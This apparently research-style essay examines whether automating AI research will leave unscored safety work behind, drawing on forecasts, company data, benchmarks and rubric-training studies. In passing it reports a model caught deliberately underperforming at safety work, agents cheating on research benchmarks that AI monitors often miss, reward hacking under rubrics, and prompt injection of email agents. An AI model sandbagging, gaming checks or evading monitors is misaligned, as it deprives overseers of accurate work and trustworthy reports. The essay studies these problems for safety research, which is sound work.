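The ratings are informed guesses, and the author, who spent about a week on the forecast, asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. A later post, *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, ranks ten safety fields by feedback quality and companies' economic incentive, and only partly agrees with the January forecast. Both put theoretical work last. But the post ranks scalable oversight first and evaluations sixth, while the forecast ranked scalable oversight fourth of its five safety areas and dangerous-capability tests first.

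The forecast and the later post also differ on interpretability, which gets full marks for feedback in the post but only 3.88 out of 10 in the forecast. The post gives it full marks because researchers can change a model's internal activity and see whether its outputs change. This tests whether they can control the model, but not whether their explanation of it is complete.

A commenter on the January forecast expects capabilities research to lose some of its advantage in feedback. Once an AI system can do most week-long tasks, the obvious way to test an improvement is to use even longer tasks, which makes each test slow unless researchers can speed it up or find a faster proxy. The commenter excludes efficiency work, which aims to keep a model's abilities the same, and pre-training, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. The objection is plausible for the other three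 capabilities areas, but it isn't enough to reverse the forecast. Even if their feedback ratings fell to the safety average of 3.4, the capabilities average would still be 5.8, against 5.2 for safety.

The same commenter points out that much safety research already uses short tests. The most natural test of whether a system is aligned would be to let it gain enough power to take over and see what it does. Nobody can run that test safely, so safety researchers have always needed quicker substitutes. Short tests make the work easier to automate, but a poor substitute could misdirect a pipeline for months.

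The forecast also has no factor for whether mediocre work is useful. Another commenter, Ben West, notes that AI control researchers need many examples of an AI system trying to insert a security flaw into code. Even crude attempts are useful to them, whereas many mediocre ideas for pre-training are probably worth little. The author agreed that this would favour AI control, data generation and dangerous-capability tests. Alignment theory would not benefit, because more mediocre definitions would only add to theorists' reading.

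Several areas may speed up together. A commenter on the later ranking thinks that models already have enough specialist knowledge but lack a general ability to do exploratory research, and that every safety field would benefit at about the same time once developers produce that ability. OpenAI makes a similar assumption when it writes that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." The ranking's author replies that models will learn some research skills, such as writing code, before others, so fields that rely on those skills will still speed up first. Both could be right if a period of uneven progress comes before a general improvement. How much safety research falls behind would then depend on how long the uneven period lasts and how fast capabilities advance during it.

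### Is safety research unusually hard to evaluate?

The gap might also be smaller if safety research is no harder to evaluate than most other research. Reviewers can check whether a safety experiment supports its conclusion, and whether other researchers build on it, about as well as they can in biology or economics. They can't check whether the work will eventually make very powerful AI systems safe, but other fields have slow final tests too. For example, nobody can train a research agent on whether its ideas cured Alzheimer's disease, because finding out would take decades.

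Capabilities research is difficult too, because a rising score helps only if researchers chose the right metric. The hypothetical company could raise its chatbot's approval ratings by making it flatter users, then lose customers who wanted accurate answers. To automate more than routine optimisation, AI companies would have to train agents to choose good questions, notice doubtful assumptions and try other approaches. They have commercial reasons to do so, and the same skills could help with safety research.

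If this argument is right, agents are more likely to learn to do unscored safety research. It gives less reason to think companies can rely on the results, because a mistake about the safety of a very capable system may be discovered only after serious harm. Companies also won't necessarily fund safety research as much as other research just because the two share the same difficulties.

### Revenue, computing power and access to models

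Even if agents could speed up every area equally, companies might not use them equally. A method that halves the cost of running a model saves money on every answer the model gives, while a clearer definition of deception may bring in nothing. The January forecast scores the capabilities areas between 8.75 and 9.38 on economic incentive and the safety areas between 1.88 and 5.38. But this factor has a weight of only 0.5, so it hardly affects the result. If it counted as much as feedback quality, the gap between the capabilities and safety averages would grow from 1.24 to 1.98.

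Companies also profit from some safety research. Customers will hesitate to let an agent read their email if a malicious message can take control of the agent, so work on prompt injection helps sell agents. The later ranking gives scalable oversight 5 out of 5 for incentive, partly because companies need it to automate other research. Theoretical alignment gets 2, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, gets 1. Both get the lowest possible mark for feedback. So commercial incentives mostly add to the disadvantage unscored safety research already has.

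Computing budgets favour large companies. According to The Rundown AI, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use in October 2026 was worth $2,400 a day at the list prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. A four-person safety group paying list prices would need $600,000 per person, or $2.4 million in total, to match the median for a year of 250 working days. OpenAI itself doesn't pay list prices. Theorists could manage with much less if they need only a few good conversations with a model, but a group that wanted to search through thousands of possible definitions could not.

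Access to the strongest models also matters. In METR's small randomised experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast, reaching in about 4.4 hours the result that the others reached in eight. The pilot used a single task with a clear score, so it can't show how much a better model would help with a conceptual question.

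The January forecast suggests that companies use each new model only for safety research for its first month, before applying it to capabilities. It also proposes that they commit a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research. Either policy would help safety as a whole, but a company could satisfy both by running more scored experiments on known failures, unless it also had to reserve part of that computing power for unscored work.

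### What companies delegate to agents

OpenAI's agents are getting better at the research tasks its staff give them. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks they finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. But the mix of tasks also changed, so the rise may be partly due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

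As an extreme example, suppose agents succeed at 50% of well-defined tasks and 10% of open-ended ones. If a third of the tasks delegated to them are well defined, their overall success rate is about 23%. If researchers learn to keep most open-ended tasks for themselves, so that nine in ten delegated tasks are well defined, the rate rises to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI's agents probably did improve, since newer models do better on many fixed tests. But a rising success rate doesn't show that agents are taking on more unscored work, and the rate could also rise because they are taking on less.

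In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, although Codex later contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. A team that made this trade would get more done on tasks agents do well, but would have fewer people for the rest.

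Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and some of the ratings behind it come from Claude itself.

Work inside companies may also be harder for agents than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts of the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time with data from OpenAI and Google. The forecast lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If this comparison is right, much capabilities research is also too messy for today's agents, and safety researchers have more time than the benchmark trends imply.

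### Safety's share of AI research

Anthropic's 26% covers research and development as a whole, and OpenAI's success rates cover whatever tasks its researchers delegate. Neither measures safety's share of AI research, which depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose the hypothetical company has grown to 100 researchers. Ten work in a safety department, and another 15 try to reduce sycophancy and prompt injection in its products. Safety's share of staff is 10% if only the department counts and 25% if the product work counts too. If the department uses 3% of the company's computing power and the product teams use 12%, safety's share of computing is 3% or 15%. A company could make safety's share seem to grow by switching from one of these figures to another, even though each is correct.

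Even a consistent count would combine scored and unscored safety work. If the product teams started running agents day and night, safety's share of computing power would rise while the number of people studying why the chatbot gives in stayed the same. Reporting the share for each area in the January forecast, and counting people and agents separately, would be more informative.

People outside AI companies can't easily tell whether safety teams gain as much from agents as other teams do. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that this was unclear and recommended that companies track it.

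### METR's tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 tests give some indication of whether models are catching up on unscored work. One measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

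Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that they failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In conceptual work, a pipeline could use one model to propose definitions of deception and another to filter them by judging the arguments for each, but the second model would be less reliable than the people it replaced.

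Models may also be improving at judgement tasks, but that wouldn't show whether the gap with checkable tasks is closing, because the two have no common scale. A model that goes from writing useless evaluations to writing mediocre ones has made progress, but that progress can't be compared with an increase in time horizon from ten hours to 20. Models could also improve steadily for a year without producing an evaluation that METR would use, then produce many in a month once they met its researchers' standard.

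The results therefore support the January forecast's order today but provide little evidence about how long it will last. METR could learn more by giving each new generation of models the same judgement tasks and having researchers rank the results without knowing which model produced them. If researchers usually preferred the newest model's evaluations to those from six months earlier, that would be evidence of progress, even if none were good enough to use yet.

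### Ways to measure automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI companies have automated their research and the effects of this automation. They consider staff surveys and tests of AI systems on research tasks the most straightforward ways to compare safety with capabilities. Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI would require much more effort.

Surveys are easy to run but can mislead. METR (2026), reviewing a section of Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that the company's survey of its staff provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and METR had earlier found that people's answers to similar surveys were poorly calibrated. For example, a safety researcher who says that an agent has doubled her output may be running twice as many experiments without learning twice as much.

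Randomised experiments avoid this problem if the outcome is measurable. In METR's pilot, which compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, a shorter running time was always better, so METR could see when one group reached the other's result. For a question in alignment theory, researchers could give every participant the same amount of time and have other theorists grade the answers without knowing which model each participant had used. This would cost more and produce noisier results, but without such experiments, measurements of AI's benefits will come mostly from the tasks where it helps most.

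Other measures, such as headcount and the distribution of computing power, track where effort goes. Breaking these figures down by research area would show a fall in total effort or in an area's share of it. Another proposed measure is how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. If it covered decisions about budgets and research priorities, it could show when agents begin to decide which directions receive funding.

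Companies have begun to publish some data about their AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports on how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data. But competition limits how much the public will learn. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect the companies' confidential information, but they could also hide the fact that one company had stopped doing a certain kind of safety research.

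None of these measures would detect substitution, so an auditor would still have to read a sample of each company's safety projects.

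## What happens when unscored research is given a metric

If a company neglects a line of safety research, one obvious remedy is to build a benchmark for it, so that agents have a score to improve.

### The case for a safety research benchmark

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, November 2026) called for a single large benchmark of AI safety research. Capabilities research already has benchmarks, and some companies sell training tasks for it, but safety research has only small benchmarks for particular parts. A large benchmark that became popular could lead AI companies to compete to have the best safety research assistant. It could also show researchers which tasks they can safely delegate, and help expose a model that deliberately does badly at safety work, as OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing.

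The proposed tasks include making models more resistant to jailbreaks, training small models, and auditing games, in which an agent looks for a problem that researchers have planted in a model. But frmsaul also lists problems that are hard to turn into a number:

- **Whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.** Researchers can test it on today's models, but the failure they fear may appear only in models that don't exist yet.
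- **Some kinds of robustness against attackers.** A benchmark contains the attacks its designers thought of, and a real attacker will look for others.

People would also still have to choose the metrics, work out how an AI system could cause harm, and interpret surprising results. frmsaul expects automation to free them for this work. Whether it does depends on the same budget decisions that determine whether agents free people for other unscored work.

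A benchmark would probably change which questions agents study, as ImageNet did for people, but only in favour of questions that somebody can turn into tasks. A benchmark can also favour some methods over others. On AuditBench, a benchmark of auditing games, Anthropic found that the most effective tools generated varied prompts for the model being audited, and that interpretability tools helped mainly on easier targets. A company that competed on this benchmark would have reason to improve its prompts instead of studying the model's internals.

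### From a question to a score

The company with the sycophantic chatbot could try to turn proposal 141, the question of why the chatbot gives in to users, into a benchmark like this:

1. **Choose a proxy.** Nobody knows why the real chatbot gives in, so nobody can mark an explanation of it. The company instead trains 20 chatbots to give in for known reasons. Ten lose confidence in their answers, and ten remain confident but defer to the user. An agent examines each chatbot and names the reason, and its score is the share it gets right. Guessing would get 50%.
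2. **Validate the proxy.** The company checks whether experienced interpretability researchers beat novices on the test, and whether methods that score well also explain other behaviour that experts already understand.
3. **Hide part of the test.** It keeps five more chatbots away from the agents, including one that gives in for a third reason.
4. **Replace the test when it stops working.** Agents might get every answer right, or learn to recognise traces of the planting instead of the reason for giving in. The company then has to build new chatbots.

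*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to validate a metric. It presents a tool that takes a researcher's description of a behaviour, generates situations that might provoke it and scores how often it appears. To test the tool, the team instructed models to show ten odd behaviours and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. On 40 conversations that people had scored by hand, the best AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. These checks suggest that Bloom measures the behaviours it is supposed to measure, but they can't show whether a behaviour was worth measuring.

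Many benchmarks would fail even this kind of check. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks that found widespread problems with whether they measured what their designers intended. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a study of 12 models in which four benchmarks of agent safety showed low agreement, so a model that leads on one may do poorly on another.

Even a validated test eventually stops being useful, and Anthropic gives two reasons. Test questions end up in the training data of new models, and models improve until the test no longer measures anything interesting. Hiding some tests, as Chen and colleagues did in their August experiment, shows whether gains carry over, but it doesn't show how an agent cheated. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI monitors could find the cheating in 169 records of agents' research.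 The typical record contained 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. A company that relied on such a monitor would keep using some benchmarks after agents had learned to exploit them.

### Neglect can move up a level

Designing the benchmark for proposal 141 is itself unscored work. If the real chatbot gives in because it learned in training that users who object are usually experts, a test built around deference and lost confidence may never reveal that, and the designers would have no score showing that they had left this reason out. Cotton-Barratt argues that conceptual work of this kind is hard to automate because there is no verifiable signal of progress. A company could therefore have hundreds of agents raising safety scores and almost nobody deciding what the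 scores should measure.

A few weeks spent designing a benchmark can support years of agents' work, so people may have much less unscored work to do than before. But mistakes in the design matter more, because every agent that uses the benchmark inherits them. Cotton-Barratt suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research itself, or at least collecting good ideas for them. Before agents could train on those benchmarks, someone would have to decide what good conceptual research is, which is also unscored work.

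### Can agents design the measures?

Agents are already useful once somebody has said what to measure. Gupta and colleagues conceived, refined and generated benchmarks for four behaviours, including a kind of sycophancy, in only a few days. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic project, an agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named. The tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, which may be the ones a company most needs to test for.

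Agents can also extend existing benchmarks. *AutoSciBench* (2026) started from human-made benchmarks and produced tasks that were harder and rated higher in quality. Agents' accuracy fell by 22 percentage points in computational biology and 26 in materials science. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes an agent that builds coding benchmarks from a software team's past changes. The agent tests each benchmark on models whose relative strength is known, and if a weak model beats a strong one, the benchmark is probably flawed. Experts rated the tasks 2.3 out of 3 on average, and the most common fault was unclear instructions.

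Agents did much worse when they had to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, gave five agents 16 hours each to write about 50 tasks that would rank ten models in the same order as a well-known coding benchmark. The agents could see the original scores of seven of the models. They did this for two such benchmarks, and the measure of success was

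agreement = pairs of models in the right order / all pairs with different original scores

A random order would score about 50%. The ten substitutes scored between 41% and 69%, and five were below 50%. One agent's substitute put 70% of pairs in the right order when both models were among the seven it had seen, but 14% when at least one was new. Newer models have since overtaken the ones these agents ran on, and ordering only ten models is too small a test for precise results. Still, the task was easier than designing a measure for a neglected question, because the agents had a right answer to aim for.

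Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether agents can decide what is worth measuring. They asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for research agents, with varying amounts of human direction:

| Benchmark | Direction from people | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | None | 98.0 |
| Does a reply answer a reviewer's criticism? | One sentence | 83.1 |
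| Does a reply answer a reviewer's criticism? | Detailed instructions and sources | 65.9 |
| Can an agent avoid ideas that have already failed? | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Can an agent avoid ideas that have already failed? | Detailed instructions and sources | 84.4 |

A score of 98 leaves future models almost no room to improve, so the benchmark the agent chose for itself was nearly useless. But that score comes from a single run, and a hard benchmark isn't necessarily a valuable one. The people in the detailed condition also supplied source material, so the difference wasn't due only to their choice of question. In another test they gave advice only on how to build the tasks, which also made the benchmark much harder. Li and colleagues conclude that deciding which problems are meaningful is "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate." METR's test of models' ability to design evaluations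 suggested the same.

One of these benchmarks, the test about failed ideas, addresses a neglected subject. It draws on medical practices that later trials overturned and psychology experiments that did not replicate, both kinds of negative result that agents rarely predict. People had to propose the subject, but the agent could then build most of the benchmark.

### Grading against written criteria

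Some research has no single number but does have recognisable features of good work. A rubric lists these features, and a person or a model checks each one. The score is

reward = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for proposal 141 might give 3 points for testing whether the chatbot still favours its first answer, 3 for distinguishing deference from lost confidence, 2 for a control group of conversations and 2 for naming a result that would refute the explanation. A plan that met every criterion except the control group would earn 0.8. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, a question with one checkable answer is just a rubric with one criterion.

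Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. Another model extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of thousands of papers. The model being trained saw only the goal, and a copy of it from before training graded its plan against the criteria. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. They found the trained model's plans sounder but less feasible. Late in training, the grader's scores kept rising after scores from a stronger model had stopped rising, so the team used an earlier version of the trained model.

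Training of this kind improves plans for goals that somebody supplies. Goel and colleagues take their goals from published papers and deliberately leave judgements of novelty and value to people, so their experiment gives no evidence that rubrics change which questions are studied. A company could still use the method on neglected questions if people wrote them down.

Rubrics can also reward the wrong things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a small model to answer medical questions. Three leading models then compared its answers with the original model's. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About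 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and only 9% to mistakes it should avoid, probably because it is easier to list useful facts than every way to be misleading. A research rubric is likely to have the same weakness, since it can require a control group but can't list every reason an experiment might be pointless.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reduces this kind of exploitation by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't rely on satisfying any particular criterion. A stronger judge's scores on new tests rose by up to 7%. However, this method can't add criteria that are missing from the full rubric.

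The best evidence on rubrics for open questions comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers and set the conditions a good result had to meet. About half of the projects, such as finding out where a simulation method breaks down, had no single metric. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because the paper didn't match its code or its numbers contradicted the evidence.

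That standard is strict, since one missing log file was enough to fail a paper. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 84% of the conditions specific to each project. The benchmark also shows an advantage of rubrics. Once experts have set the conditions, a model can grade any number of attempts, whereas Kirgis and colleagues needed an expert for every paper. The benchmark also includes exploratory projects, chosen by scientists, that an ordinary benchmark would have left out.

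### Keeping the best idea of each kind

Another way to protect unusual work is to stop all ideas from competing with one another. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, divides ideas into categories and keeps the best one in each:

1. Make an empty slot for each category.
2. Score a few starting ideas and put them in their slots.
3. Pick a filled slot at random and change the idea in it.
4. Score the new idea and work out its category.
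5. If that category's slot is empty or holds an idea with a lower score, put the new idea there. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the chatbot company has separate slots for new training data, new training methods and new prompts. The company keeps a prompt that reduces sycophancy by 5 points even if new training data reduces it by 20, and a later change may improve the prompt.

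If the company added a slot for explanations, proposal 141 would no longer have to beat any training method. But explanations don't lower the sycophancy rate, so they would all score about zero, and chance would decide which one kept the slot. So far, the evidence is that such techniques add variety to the methods but not to the questions. AlphaEvolve keeps varied programs in a similar way, but it still works on a problem the user has set. The different starting points and novelty filters in Anthropic's experiments also left the question unchanged.

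### Reserving money and computing time

A company can also set aside resources for work that nobody has to score. The best evidence that this changes what people study comes from biology. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute tolerates early failure and lets scientists change direction, while the government grants had shorter review cycles and goals fixed in advance. The institute's scientists produced many more highly cited papers and moved into new areas more often. The institute selects people it expects to be exceptional, so the funding may not explain the whole difference. Its scientists also chose their own questions, which an agent with a larger budget would not necessarily do.

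AI companies have found such promises hard to keep. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new alignment team over four years. The team broke up in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had been struggling for computing power. Before it broke up, the team's researchers had used the reserved resources to pose and publish a new question, the weak-to-strong problem, which Anthropic later gave to its agents.

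Governments can fund work that companies have little reason to pay for. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which offers about £15 million to outside researchers for work on topics that include complexity theory and game theory. The list of topics doesn't show whether anyone has changed what they work on. The institute could find out by comparing what grant recipients study over the next few years with what similar applicants who narrowly missed a grant study.

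Reserved computing time lets agents run experiments but doesn't provide anyone to read the results. If the chatbot company gave proposal 141 a thousand GPU-hours and no researcher, its agents would probably run many small experiments and write a report that nobody had time to check. Paying one interpretability researcher for a month might achieve more, even with a much smaller computing budget.
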